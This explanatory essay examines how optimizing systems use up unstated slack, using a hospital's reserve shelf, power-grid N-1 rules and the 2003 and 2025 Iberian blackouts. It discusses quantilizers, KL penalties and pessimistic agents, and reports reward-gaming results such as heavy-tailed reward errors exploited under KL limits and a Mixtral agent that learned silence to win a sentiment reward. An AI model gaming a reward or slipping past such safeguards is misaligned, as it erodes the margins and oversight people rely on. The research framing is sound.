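Suppose human buyers at the hospital empty the reserve in 1% of their plans, perhaps by mistake or during a drive to cut costs. An optimizer empties it every time. A quantilizer with q at 0.1 chooses at random from the cheapest tenth of the human plans. The plans that empty the reserve save the most, so all of them are in that tenth and make up 10% of it. The quantilizer therefore empties the reserve 10% of the time, which is ten times the human rate and the most that the 1/q bound allows.

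Worst-case bounds are often loose, but this one will tend to be tight for slack. Using up a buffer frees resources for the stated goal, so plans that do this rank highest.

The purchasing system also chooses more than once. Over 22 independent choices, it has about a 90% chance (1 − 0.9²²) of emptying the reserve at least once, compared with about 20% for the human buyers. MIRI notes Taylor's own finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

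The harm depends on what happens after the shelf is empty. If the system chooses afresh each day and refills the shelf whenever its plan includes a reserve, the shelf is empty on a tenth of all days. The risk that the ward closes within 1,000 days is then about 10%, compared with 63% under the optimizer and 1% under the human buyers. But if the system never refills the shelf, it stays empty from the first time it runs out, which happens after ten days on average, and the risk over 1,000 days is again about 63%.

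One remedy is to quantilize whole policies, so that the system settles all 22 choices with a single draw. If it quantilizes each choice separately, a sequence of choices can become ten times as likely at every step, or 10²² times as likely overall. With a single draw, no policy can become more than ten times as likely as it was among the buyers.

How much this helps depends on whether a few buyers always empty the shelf or all buyers occasionally do. Suppose one buyer in 100 always empties it and the others never do. A single draw has a 10% chance of picking such a buyer, so the chance of at least one emptying falls from 90% to 10%. Suppose instead that every buyer has a 1% chance of emptying the shelf at each choice. About 20% of their 22-choice sequences then include an emptying. Because these sequences are the cheapest and more than fill the top tenth, the quantilizer is certain to pick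 one of them. It would still empty the shelf less often in total, about 1.2 times on average instead of 2.2.

*Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* extends quantilization to decision processes with a finite number of states. It gives a polynomial-time algorithm for computing a quantilizing policy, so quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization.

The base distribution matters more. Many organisations have already cut their stock close to the minimum, and a quantilizer that learns from their buyers amplifies the habit:

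| Human plans that empty the reserve | Quantilizer's chance per choice, q = 0.1 | Chance of at least one emptying in 22 choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 20% |
| 1% | 10% | 90% |
| 5% | 50% | over 99.9% |
| 10% or more | 100% | 100% |

Once a tenth of the human plans empty the shelf, the quantilizer does exactly what the optimizer would. This could happen even at a hospital with careful buyers if the hospital later retrained the system on records of the quantilizer's own purchases. The share of plans that empty the shelf would rise from 1% to 10%, and the next quantilizer would always empty it.

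A larger q weakens the effect, but if emptying the shelf is the buyers' cheapest action, the system is less safe than the buyers at any q below 1. Choosing q well also requires some idea of how often the buyers do harm, which is hard to know for a buffer nobody has mentioned. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) leaves open the question of when a quantilizing agent could adapt its own threshold from experience.

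### Penalties on divergence from a base policy

Developers of language models have a softer way to keep a system near trusted behaviour. They train the model to earn reward, often from a second model that predicts what people will approve of, and subtract a penalty for drifting from the model they started with:

reward − λ · KL(new policy ‖ base policy)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions P and Q is

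KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) · log(P(a)/Q(a))

This penalty is zero when P and Q are identical and infinite if P ever does something that Q never does. It is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. AUP penalises changes in what an agent could achieve, whereas this penalty depends only on how the agent's choices differ from those of the base policy.

A KL penalty limits the average of the log ratio, while a quantilizer limits the ratio for every option. The difference is large in the depot. A quantilizer with q at 0.1 diverges from the human buyers by log 10, or about 2.3 nats. An optimizer limited to the same divergence can empty the reserve in up to 64% of its plans, because nearly all of the divergence can come from that one change. If divergence is penalized instead of capped, the best policy multiplies each option's base probability by a factor proportional to exp(reward/λ), as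 *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) sets out, and this factor is unbounded if the reward is.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies when such penalties fail. It writes the reward as U = V + X, where V is true utility and X is the error in the reward. Whether a penalty fails depends on how quickly very large errors become rare. The error is light-tailed if extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast, as in the bell curve, and heavy-tailed if they become rare more slowly, as in the distribution of financial returns.

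With heavy-tailed error, a policy can earn arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the base policy, by very occasionally producing an enormous error. Suppose that under the base policy the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³. A new policy raises that probability to 10/t and leaves everything else in proportion. This adds roughly 10 or more to the average reward, because an error larger than t now occurs 10/t of the time. The divergence from the base policy is about 0.15 nats for t = 1,000 and only about 0.0003 for t = 1,000,000. The new policy behaves almost exactly like the base policy, so true utility barely changes if it is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

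Quantilizing doesn't avoid the problem. Kwa and colleagues also consider a system that picks at random among options whose reward exceeds a threshold, which is nearly what a quantilizer does. If the error in the reward is independent of true utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold brings expected utility back to the base policy's level, because almost all the options above a high threshold are there due to a large error and are no better than average.

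They found a more hopeful result when the error is light-tailed and independent of true utility. If true utility also has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty makes expected utility grow without limit. They examined two reward models for language systems, using up to 30,000 random text sequences and 16,000 written by a language model, and the rewards looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for sequences with extreme rewards. Using the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.026.

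For slack, independence matters more than the tails. The purchasing system's savings are limited because stock can't fall below zero, so its reward has no heavy tail to exploit. But the error is closely tied to the reward, which overstates a plan's value precisely when the plan saves money by removing the reserve. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real errors probably aren't independent of utility either, and they give an example in which the good result fails without independence even though the reward is right on average.

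### When the base policy is only an imitation

These results assume that developers have the trusted base policy. In practice, they rarely do and have to train a model to imitate it. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this weakens the protection considerably.

Suppose the trusted buyers never take a certain action, but the imitator is uncertain about this and gives the action a probability of one in a million. By the usual standard the imitator is an excellent copy, because the buyers' divergence from it is tiny. An agent that copies the imitator exactly, taking the action one time in a million, has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the real buyers.

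A capable agent can go much further in situations the training data does not cover. Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal imitator that weighs every computable hypothesis about how people behave and favours simple ones. For each ordinary hypothesis, another makes the same predictions until some new event occurs, then predicts that people will maximise the reward. The second hypothesis needs a slightly longer program, so the imitator gives it less weight, but only by a factor set by the extra length. Once the event occurs, the agent can start maximising the reward and incur only a small, one-time penalty. For a given event, the bound on that penalty doesn't depend on how much data the imitator has seen or how long the agent keeps maximising the reward. With more data, an event has to be more complicated to be unprecedented, but this raises the penalty extremely slowly.

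They looked for the same pattern in a language model, Mixtral. Their agent played a teacher in a conversation of 256 tokens (short pieces of text) and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Unmodified Mixtral served as the base policy and played the student. The agent had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which reliably earned half the maximum reward. The agent incurred most of the penalty in its first few turns, after which the base model also predicted continued silence. A language model that compared the transcripts preferred the original teacher to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

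Ten nats corresponds to behavior the base model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence, so the agent had probably moved further from real people than its budget suggests. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was at least as common.

"Keep the shelf empty" is also a simple policy. Buyers' records can't show what they would do in the first week with a new supplier, so an imitator trained on those records would have to give this policy some weight. The purchasing system could pay for the switch once and save on storage from then on.

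Cohen and colleagues propose using a pessimistic imitator as the base policy. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator assigns. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a person for help with the remainder. If the true demonstrator is among the plausible models, staying close to this imitator restricts the agent at least as much as staying close to the real demonstrator would. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. The imitator would also protect the depot only as well as the real buyers do, and they empty the shelf in 1% of their plans.

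### Planning for the worst case

The pessimistic imitator takes a cautious view of how people behave. Conservative planning can take the same attitude to how the world works. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent that holds many world-models, each a full hypothesis about which observations and rewards follow from its actions. It weighs them by their prior plausibility and how well they have predicted events so far. At each step it takes the most probable models until they cover a fixed share β of the total weight, such as 95%, and chooses the policy π that achieves

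max over policies π of (min over these models of the expected discounted reward of π)

The agent judges each policy by the plausible model under which that policy does worst. A higher β makes the agent consider more models and so become more pessimistic.

Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe. At each step the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs and estimates the reward it would earn by acting like the mentor. The mentor chooses the action if this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that the chance of it deferring to the mentor falls to zero.

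Their safety theorem covers events that have never happened and that fall below a limit on how hard they are to compute. For any such event, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't be the first to cause it, even if nobody has described the event or knows that it would be bad. The proof uses a model that matches the real world until the event occurs and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. Until then, this model and the true model predict the same observations, so its weight stays a fixed fraction of the true model's. With β close enough to 1, the agent always takes the model into account. Causing the event is then worth zero in the worst case, so the agent does something else or defers to the mentor.

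This would protect a reserve that has never been empty. The purchasing system could not rule out that an empty shelf ends all reward, so it would leave the stock alone or let the mentor decide. But if a buyer has emptied the shelf even once and the rewards continued, the system would discard the model that predicted disaster, and the reserve would lose its protection.

In an example from Cohen and Hutter, a mentor flips a fair coin to choose between two actions, one of which yields twice as much reward as the other. The agent eventually chooses the higher-reward action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. Buyers who empty the shelf in 1% of their plans would likewise show the agent that emptying it is possible and yields high reward. Many buffers will have such precedents, because people keep buffers to draw on them.

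The agent might still keep the reserve out of pessimism about the ward closing, which has never happened. Suppose it takes seriously a model in which the closure ends all reward. Let r be the daily reward with a full shelf and r + c the reward with an empty one. An empty shelf brings a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of losing everything that follows, so emptying it is worthwhile only if

c/r > 0.001γ/(1 − γ)

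The saving would have to raise the daily reward by about 10% with the discount factor γ at 0.99, and double it with γ at 0.999. A higher γ made no difference to the ordinary optimizer, but here it helps protect the shelf. Even so, the reserve accounts for almost all of the storage cost, so the saving could easily pass either threshold. The protection also depends on the agent having no evidence against a false model, since under the real reward a closed ward goes on saving money.

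A planner could instead be pessimistic about what people want. If one plausible objective gave value to a full shelf, emptying the shelf would be a loss in the worst case. But somebody would first have to include such an objective among the possibilities, or the system would have to learn it from people.

Cohen and Hutter's agent also requires far too much computation to run, except with very simple sets of models. They hope practical approximations would keep its properties.

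### Whether the safety is worth its cost

Work by Cross and colleagues in 2026 gave some support to the case for limiting optimization. Besides agents that trade attributes at the wrong rates, they studied agents trained to have values very close to human ones. In one model, an agent passes testing if its values stay within a small tolerance of human values on all but a small fraction of the sampled states. However strict the test, some value function passes it and still leads to the worst possible state. Cross and colleagues construct one by adding a spike to human values at the worst state, too narrow for the test to catch, so that a strong enough optimizer pursues that state.

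They conclude that designers should limit optimization pressure as well as improve training, and suggest quantilizers, which they think might be easier to redirect once people notice a mistake. They don't analyse quantilizers, but Taylor's bound provides part of the missing analysis. If the base distribution is the one the testers sampled from, and the values differ noticeably on fewer than 1 in 1,000 of its states, a quantilizer with q at 0.1 lands on such a state less than 1% of the time. This works because those states are rare in the base distribution, but using up a buffer may not be rare there.

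In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which describes Google DeepMind's safety strategy, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) reject quantilizers, arguing that limiting optimization restricts an agent's planning and execution as much on harmless tasks as on dangerous ones. They don't expect the added safety to justify this restriction. They see more promise in having the agent plan as if an adversary had chosen the world it faces. The purest forms of this approach also have large drawbacks, but they think designers could reduce these and keep the safety benefits. They note that most of these methods had not been tried in frontier systems.

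*Quantilizers and Generative Models* makes the objection more precise for systems that draw on a model of human behaviour. Choosing from the top fraction q adds log₂(1/q) bits of optimization, which is only 3.3 bits when q is 0.1. Each further bit doubles the bound on expected harm. Developers who want more capability would probably do better by training a larger model for longer.

The best reply is that how much a quantilizer gives up depends on how good its base distribution already is. Best-of-N sampling, a simple approximation to a quantilizer, draws N options from the base policy and takes the one with the highest score. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the highest reward that any method can reach at each level of KL divergence, and finds in experiments that best-of-N comes close to it throughout. So best-of-N captures most of the reward available near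 the base policy. It gives up the reward available further away, but a capable base policy may leave little there that people want.

In the depot, the human buyers already keep the ward supplied, and the main gain left from searching harder is the saving from leaving a shelf empty. The hospital loses nothing it values by giving that up. The objection is stronger in fields like drug discovery, where the best plan may be one no person would have produced.

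However, a low cost does not make the reserve safe. If the purchasing system drew ten human plans and chose the cheapest, it would empty the shelf whenever any of the ten plans did, which would happen 9.6% of the time.

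## The view that slack must be stated: power grids and inventories

To protect their reserves, engineers who run power grids and warehouses name the failures the system has to survive and work out how much spare capacity this takes. They then give the optimizer that amount as a hard constraint, which it may not break for any saving. They don't use a general penalty on change or copy trusted habits. Slack stated this way is no longer an unmentioned attribute, so the argument that an optimizer will drive such attributes to their floors doesn't apply to it.

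### The N-1 criterion

A grid's elements are its lines, transformers, generators and similar equipment. A contingency is a named failure of one or more of them. When a line fails, its power shifts to the remaining lines almost at once. If that overloads a second line, protective equipment disconnects it too, and the others must carry even more. This cascade can happen faster than people can react, so the grid needs spare capacity before the first failure.

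The N-1 criterion requires a grid with N elements to keep working after it loses any one of them. In the European Union, the rule comes from Commission Regulation 2017/1485, the guideline on operating transmission systems. After a failure, the remaining elements must stay within the limits on current, voltage and stability. Each operator keeps a contingency list that covers the loss of any single element and, depending on the risk, some multiple losses with a common cause, such as two lines on the same pylons. Operators don't have to secure the grid against several unrelated failures at once. The regulation also lets them fall short of the criterion while they prepare and carry out remedies after a failure.

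The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) applies the same idea to planning in its standard TPL-001. Planners simulate the loss of each generator, line and transformer. After any such loss, the grid must stay stable and no equipment may exceed its rating. With narrow exceptions, only customers served by the failed element may lose power. The standard also covers some double failures, such as the loss of a second line after operators have adjusted to losing the first, but in many of those cases it allows plans that cut customers off. For extreme events, such as the loss of a whole substation, planners only have to study the consequences and consider ways to reduce them.

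Meeting the N-1 criterion takes continual work because the available elements keep changing. On 4 July 2025, twelve of the Czech grid's 400-kilovolt (kV) lines were out of service for modernisation, maintenance or repairs. ENTSO-E (2025), the association of European transmission operators, reports that planners had prepared remedies for three contingencies to keep the grid N-1 secure.

The N-1 rule leaves capacity unused. Suppose two identical parallel lines connect a distant power station to a city, and each can carry 100 MW. An optimizer that maximises throughput loads both fully and delivers 200 MW. If either line fails, the other has to carry twice its limit, so it disconnects too and the city gets nothing from the station. Under N-1, the two lines together may carry only 100 MW, so each runs half empty almost every day. The unused share is smaller when there are more lines. Three may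 carry 200 MW out of 300, and eleven may carry 1,000 MW out of 1,100.

### Security-constrained power flow

Grid operators decide how much each power station should produce by solving a problem called optimal power flow, which finds the cheapest way to meet demand within the grid's limits. The security-constrained version repeats those limits for every contingency:

minimise C(u)

subject to gₖ(xₖ, u) = 0 and hₖ(xₖ, u) ≤ 0, for k = 0, 1, …, K

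Here u is the set of choices, such as each station's output, and C is their cost. Case 0 is the intact grid, and cases 1 to K are the contingencies. For each case, xₖ describes the resulting voltages and flows, gₖ makes them obey the laws of physics, and hₖ keeps them within limits. The same u has to satisfy every case. In the two-line example, a total flow of f puts f/2 on each line in the intact grid, so f can be as high as 200 MW. In the two cases where a line is missing, all of f goes through the remaining line, so f can't exceed 100 MW.

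A less strict version lets operators make adjustments after a failure, within what the equipment can do in the time available. If the surviving line can carry 120 MW for 15 minutes, and a power station in the city can add 20 MW within that time, the two lines may together carry 120 MW in normal operation. The lines need less spare capacity because the city's station now holds part of the reserve.

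Suppose the city needs 200 MW, the distant station charges $20 per megawatt-hour and the local one charges $50. Without N-1, the city buys everything from the distant station for $4,000 an hour. With N-1, it buys 100 MW from each and pays $7,000, so the margin costs $3,000 an hour. Each extra megawatt the lines could safely carry would save $30 an hour. An impact penalty requires somebody to choose λ before it protects anything, whereas a constraint fixes the amount of protection first and its price follows from the solution.

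The constraint applies regardless of how likely a failure is. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each hour that one of the lines fails, that the city would then lose 200 MW for three hours, and that every missing megawatt-hour does $10,000 of damage. The expected damage is $600 an hour, far less than the margin costs. An optimizer with this estimate in its objective would load both lines fully, which the constraint forbids. If the estimate is right, the city is wasting money. But the estimate may leave out something important, such as a cascade that spreads to the next city, and then the constraint protects people from the mistake.

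The size of the list also limits the method. A grid with 10,000 elements has 10,000 single failures but almost 50 million pairs. Engineers can screen out most of the harmless cases, but they still have to decide which combinations need a constraint. The constraints cover only the cases on the list, whether a person, a solver or a learned controller chooses how to run the grid.

### Safety stock

Inventory managers state their margin as a number of units. The calculation starts from the lead time L, the number of days between ordering a unit and receiving it, because a new order can't help before then. If demand varies independently from day to day with standard deviation σ, its variance over L days is Lσ², and its standard deviation is σ√L. The manager picks a multiple z of that deviation to hold above expected demand:

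safety stock = z · σ · √L

If z is 2 and demand follows a bell curve, the stock lasts through about 98% of order cycles. In the depot example, the lead time is four days. If the ward's daily use averages 30 units with a standard deviation of 10, instead of being exactly 30, the safety stock is 2 × 10 × √4 = 40 units, which is the reserve on the ward's shelf. Someone at the hospital might have calculated it years ago and passed on the number without the reason for it.

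The formula assumes that every order arrives on time. If the lead time varies too, with a standard deviation of s days, each day of delay exposes the ward to another day's demand, d. The two sources of variance add up:

safety stock = z · √(Lσ² + d²s²)

With s at one day, this gives 2 × √(400 + 900), or about 72 units. Late supply contributes more than twice as much variance as the demand covered by the first formula. A hospital that kept only 40 units would run short in about 13% of order cycles instead of 2%.

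Both formulas also assume that each day's demand is independent of the previous day's. In an epidemic, high demand tends to last. In the extreme case, where demand on all four days rises and falls together, the standard deviation over the lead time is Lσ instead of σ√L, and the ward would need 80 units even with punctual deliveries.

| What the rule names | Reserve needed |
|---|---|
| One missed delivery, with use at exactly 30 a day | 30 |
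| Independent variation in daily demand | 40 |
| The same, with lead time varying by a day | 72 |
| Demand that rises and falls together, with punctual supply | 80 |

Every figure in the table is calculated correctly. The figures differ because the rules name different things, and a purchasing system given the smallest figure could not detect that something was missing.

### What the 2003 blackout added

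Much of what grid rules state comes from lessons learned from failures. The power industry founded NERC in 1968 in response to the 1965 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. On 14 August 2003, a larger blackout cut off about 50 million people in the same region. The U.S.–Canada Power System Outage Task Force found in its 2004 final report that the grid in northern Ohio was secure at 15:05 that afternoon and could have withstood any one of more than 800 contingencies, including the loss of the line that failed next.

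That line touched a tree while carrying less than half its rated load. FirstEnergy, the utility that ran it, had let trees grow too tall beneath its lines. Its alarm software had also stopped working about 50 minutes earlier, so the control room didn't realise anything had happened.

This mattered because N-1 security has to be renewed after each failure. A grid that has just survived the loss of one line may not survive the loss of another, and the rules of the time gave operators 30 minutes to make it secure again. FirstEnergy did not do this. A second major line touched a tree 26 minutes after the first, and a third did so about nine minutes later. Neither was carrying more power than it was rated for. The remaining lines took on more and more power. Soon after 16:05, the loss of another large line set off a cascade that reached New York and Ontario within minutes.

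Every case simulated in the N-1 studies depended on the space between lines and trees. The studies took this buffer as given, but neglect had used it up on several lines at once. The Task Force also criticised FirstEnergy for voltage studies that didn't reflect what the area needed to stay stable. Clearance became a stated margin only after the blackout. The US Congress made reliability standards enforceable in 2005, and a later NERC standard requires utilities to keep trees away from major lines.

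### Which margin was missing in Spain and Portugal

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes it as Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

Central to the blackout was *reactive power*, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. When a grid produces more of it than its equipment absorbs, voltage rises. Lines carrying little ordinary power produce more reactive power, so a lightly loaded grid needs something to absorb it. Large conventional power stations can adjust how much they absorb as the voltage changes, which engineers call dynamic voltage control. Spanish rules had renewable plants absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to the ordinary power they were producing, whatever the voltage.

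The grid met N-1 that morning by the operator's normal checks. The Government of Spain's *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee for the analysis* (2025) records that from 10:11 the operator, Red Eléctrica, limited renewable output in Extremadura so that a single failure would not overload the lines there. In its *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), Red Eléctrica maintains that conditions at noon complied fully with its operating procedures. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but the government's committee also found that voltages had stayed within the permitted range during the morning, and it identified no single failure that could explain the collapse.

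However, those checks relied on voltage control that was weaker than it looked. Red Eléctrica had scheduled ten conventional power stations to provide it on 28 April. One became unavailable the evening before, and according to Government of Spain (2025), the operator didn't replace it for the middle of the day. EPRI, an electricity research institute, reports that the number of scheduled units that could control voltage was the lowest of the year so far.

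The stations that did run absorbed less reactive power than planners expected. Red Eléctrica (2025) explains that its planning calculations always assume that generators obey the voltage rules. But ENTSO-E's panel found that these rules only required conventional stations to match a reference value at least 75% of the time, did not specify how quickly they should respond, and attached no economic consequence to falling short. Enlit's account of the panel's findings notes that similar gaps between expected and actual reactive power had appeared in Spain before. Planners therefore counted on a margin that the rules only partly stated and did not guarantee.

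The operator then used part of the remaining slack to control swings in power and voltage, which began at 12:03 and again at 12:19. Operators calmed the swings by connecting more lines and cutting exports, as their protocols required, but both steps left lines carrying less power, which raised the voltage. Voltage had dipped during the swings, so operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power. At 12:32, when voltage began its final rise, only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected. Staff had to connect the rest by hand and ran out of time. They had also asked for another conventional station in the south, but it needed an hour and a half to start, so, like a hospital order with a four-day lead time, it could not replace a reserve that was needed immediately.

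The first large loss came at 12:32:57, when a transformer near Granada disconnected 355 MW of generation. Nineteen seconds later, 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz, and another 928 MW followed almost at once. Each lost plant stopped absorbing reactive power and left the lines carrying less power, so voltage rose further and disconnected the next plant. Spanish rules left little room for such a rise because they allowed the 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV but required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, as Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains. Some generators disconnected earlier than the rules allowed.

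Red Eléctrica concludes that the events went far beyond N-1. It counts from the first swing as N-1 to the loss of a nuclear plant as N-12, though part of that count is doubtful. It lists the conventional stations' failure to absorb enough reactive power as N-3, but that shortfall had occurred before, so it is a standing condition rather than a sudden failure. In the notation of security-constrained power flow, it belongs in case 0, the description of the intact grid. Most of the later numbers refer to disconnections within the cascade, and the N-1 criterion exists to prevent cascades.

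An N-1 secure grid should also survive the loss of a single transformer carrying 355 MW. Voltage was already rising, so the loss at Granada was not the only cause of the collapse. But because the grid collapsed only half a minute later, it was probably no longer N-1 secure when the transformer was lost, even though its voltages were still within their limits. It most likely met the criterion in the planners' model but not in reality.

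The parties still disagree about who was responsible for the gap. Aelec, an association of Spanish utilities, blames Red Eléctrica, as the Energy Institute reports, while Red Eléctrica blames the generators. The government's committee left open whether the operator had scheduled too little voltage control, the scheduled stations had delivered too little, or both. There is less doubt that the margin was missing. Simulations by the expert panel, which Power Magazine summarises, indicate that larger reserves for handling reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

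The grid had plenty of another buffer, *inertia*, which comes from heavy spinning machines and slows changes in the grid's frequency. Red Eléctrica calculates that Spain had more inertia that day than ENTSO-E recommends. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's finding that even much more would not have kept the grid synchronised with the rest of Europe. The emergency defences worked as designed but didn't help. They disconnect customers when generation falls short, and the drop in demand reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage further.

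### How buffers wear away without an AI

Prices had also disturbed the grid that morning. Between about 10:30 and 11:10, Spanish solar output fell when it should have been rising, and the weather did not explain it. The government's committee thinks the most likely reason is that the market price had turned negative, reaching about −€10 per megawatt-hour. Producers saved money by switching off, and voltage rose as their plants stopped absorbing reactive power. Because the price covered energy but not voltage, each producer had a reason to use up a buffer they all shared.

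Bouchaud (2024), in *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance*, reviews models of how such pressure can make a whole system fragile. In one of them, each failure causes R₀ further failures on average. If R₀ is below 1, a single failure leads to an average total of

1/(1 − R₀)

Suppose the failures are late deliveries, each of which can make others late, and spare stock keeps R₀ low. When R₀ is 0.5, one late delivery leads to an average of two in total, counting itself. If managers cut stock until R₀ reaches 0.9, the average rises to 10, and at 0.99 it is 100. The same small cut in stock therefore does far more damage when R₀ is already close to 1. Even when R₀ equals 1 and the average cascade size is infinite, most cascades are small, so the system may look healthy for a long time.

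Bouchaud also explains why a system might drift towards that point. In an epidemic, people take precautions while infections are rising and drop them once infections fall, which keeps R₀ close to 1. Managers who rebuild stock after a shortage and trim it in quiet years could produce the same pattern. Bouchaud argues that efficiency and resilience are often incompatible, and warns of unintended consequences when the welfare function (the measure that policy tries to improve) doesn't explicitly include resilience. This is close to the argument about unmentioned attributes, except that the optimizer here is a whole economy.

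People can produce a result that none of them intends. Helbing and Balietti (2010), in *Fundamental and Real-World Challenges in Economics*, give the example of stop-and-go traffic. Every driver tries to make the best progress, but the smooth flow that would suit them all is unstable.

These models are better at supporting the mechanism than at measuring it. In *Non-Equilibrium Economics*, Bouchaud (2026) calls them plausible scenarios and acknowledges that there is no "smoking gun" in the data. One of their predictions might still be useful. If a force of strength κ pulls a quantity back to its normal level while random shocks of size σ disturb it, the variance of the quantity is σ²/2κ. Halving the restoring force doubles the variance, so ordinary shocks should cause larger swings before anything breaks. There would be no such warning with the ward's empty shelf. The government's committee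 on the Iberian blackout found that everyday events produced unusual changes in voltage that morning, which it attributed to weak voltage control. This fits the prediction, although one morning is weak evidence.

Toyota made low inventories famous, but after the 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan interrupted its supplies, it decided to state how much reserve it needed. Reuters reported in March 2021 that the company had required suppliers to hold two to six months' worth of computer chips, depending on how long new ones took to arrive. This reserve helped Toyota keep producing for several months in early 2021 while a chip shortage shut down rivals' factories. But the shortage continued, the pandemic closed suppliers in South-East Asia, and Toyota announced that it would cut its planned global production for September by about 40%.

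### What a stated margin guarantees

If the failure is on the list, the model of the system is correct, and the margin exists, the system survives. No general safeguard so far gives that guarantee. In the depot example, the quantilizer still emptied the shelf in 10% of its choices. A purchasing system with a hard minimum of 30 units never empties it, however much that would save on storage. The hospital doesn't have to trust the purchasing system's values or limit how well it searches.

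But the constraint protects only the amount it specifies. If the hospital requires the ward to survive any one missed delivery and sets the limit at an average day's use, the system will cut the reserve from 40 units to 30, because the other 10, which people kept out of habit, are still unstated slack. If the ward uses exactly 30 units every day, it remains safe. If use varies as in the safety-stock formula, demand exceeds 30 on half of all days, so half of the failed deliveries leave the ward short. If any shortage closes the ward, the cut raises the risk of closure over 1,000 days from about 15% to about 39%.

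The rule also has to specify when people may use the reserve. An absolute ban on going below 30 units would stop the ward from using the reserve when a delivery fails, which is when it is needed. Grid rules give operators time to restore N-1 after a failure. The hospital would need a similar rule that lets the ward draw on the reserve after a failed delivery and requires the purchasing system to refill it by the next day.

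The wording of a stated margin can also leave gaps. A system that has to keep 30 units on the shelf could buy the cheapest ones, which expire next week. It could also save money by cutting spare capacity that the rule doesn't mention, such as a backup refrigerator for the supply. The hospital can add a constraint for each of these, but only after somebody has thought of it. Renewable plants in Spain had been technically able to control voltage dynamically for years, but the written rules left out this useful spare capacity, neither requiring nor allowing the plants to use it.

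Engineers can extend their lists because many people study every large blackout and publish what they find. No expert panel studies a hospital ward's reserve, and no standard mentions the nurse who has no fixed duties on Tuesday afternoons. The hospital has to discover such a margin before it can state it.

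## The view that the system should infer slack or ask about it

Some researchers propose that a system should learn what people rely on before it changes anything, either by inferring it from how people have arranged the world or by asking them. For example, a hospital that has to discover its own margins could leave part of the search to its purchasing system, which has access to every stock level and order and can ask the staff questions.

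### What a full shelf reveals

A home that people have lived in for years already reflects much of what they want. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) treat the state of such an environment as evidence of people's preferences. In their example, Alice sends a robot to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in its path. Alice has already spent some time in the room, and relatively few ways of moving about would have left the vase whole, so she probably took care to avoid it. Shah and colleagues point out that people easily forget to specify such preferences because the world already satisfies them. Most unstated slack is easy to forget for the same reason.

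Their method, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), works backwards from a single state, s₀, which is the one the robot finds when it arrives:

1. Describe every state by a list of features, such as the number of broken vases, and suppose that Alice's reward is a weighted sum of them. The weights, θ, are unknown.
2. Suppose that Alice acted for T steps before the robot came, usually but not always choosing well. The probability of each action is proportional to exp(Q), where Q is roughly the action's Q-value under θ.
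3. For a given θ, add up the probabilities of all the pasts that end in s₀:

   P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(past | θ)

4. Adjust θ until s₀ is as probable as possible, allowing for a prior over the weights.
5. Have the robot maximise Alice's inferred reward plus a multiple of the reward she specified.

Step 4 adjusts the weights by comparing the pasts that could have led to s₀ with what Alice would have done if the current weights were right. If the current weights imply that she likes broken vases, the simulated Alice breaks the vase, but the vase stays whole in every past that leads to s₀. The method therefore lowers the weight on broken vases.

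In the depot example, suppose the reserve expires every week and the effort of reordering it lowers a buyer's reward by 2. A buyer who places no value on a full shelf reorders with probability 1/(1 + e²), or about 12%. A buyer who values a full shelf at 5 gains a net 3 by reordering, so the probability rises to 1/(1 + e⁻³), or about 95%. A full shelf is thus about eight times as likely if the buyer values it, and ten weekly refills in the order book would be about a billion (8¹⁰) times as likely. The evidence is this strong because refilling takes effort that an indifferent buyer would avoid.

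A single look at the shelf is weaker evidence than one at a vase. A vase broken last year is still broken, so an intact one is evidence about everything Alice has done since then. A shelf can be empty in March and full in April, so the purchasing system would do better to use the order records as well.

Shah and colleagues compared RLSP with two impact penalties in small grid worlds. One penalised any departure from the starting state's features, and the other was relative reachability. The table shows whether the robot did what Alice wanted.

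| World | Specified reward alone | Penalty on departures | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the robot's path | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Toy train that moves by itself | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Apples to harvest, with no reward specified | No | No | No | Yes |
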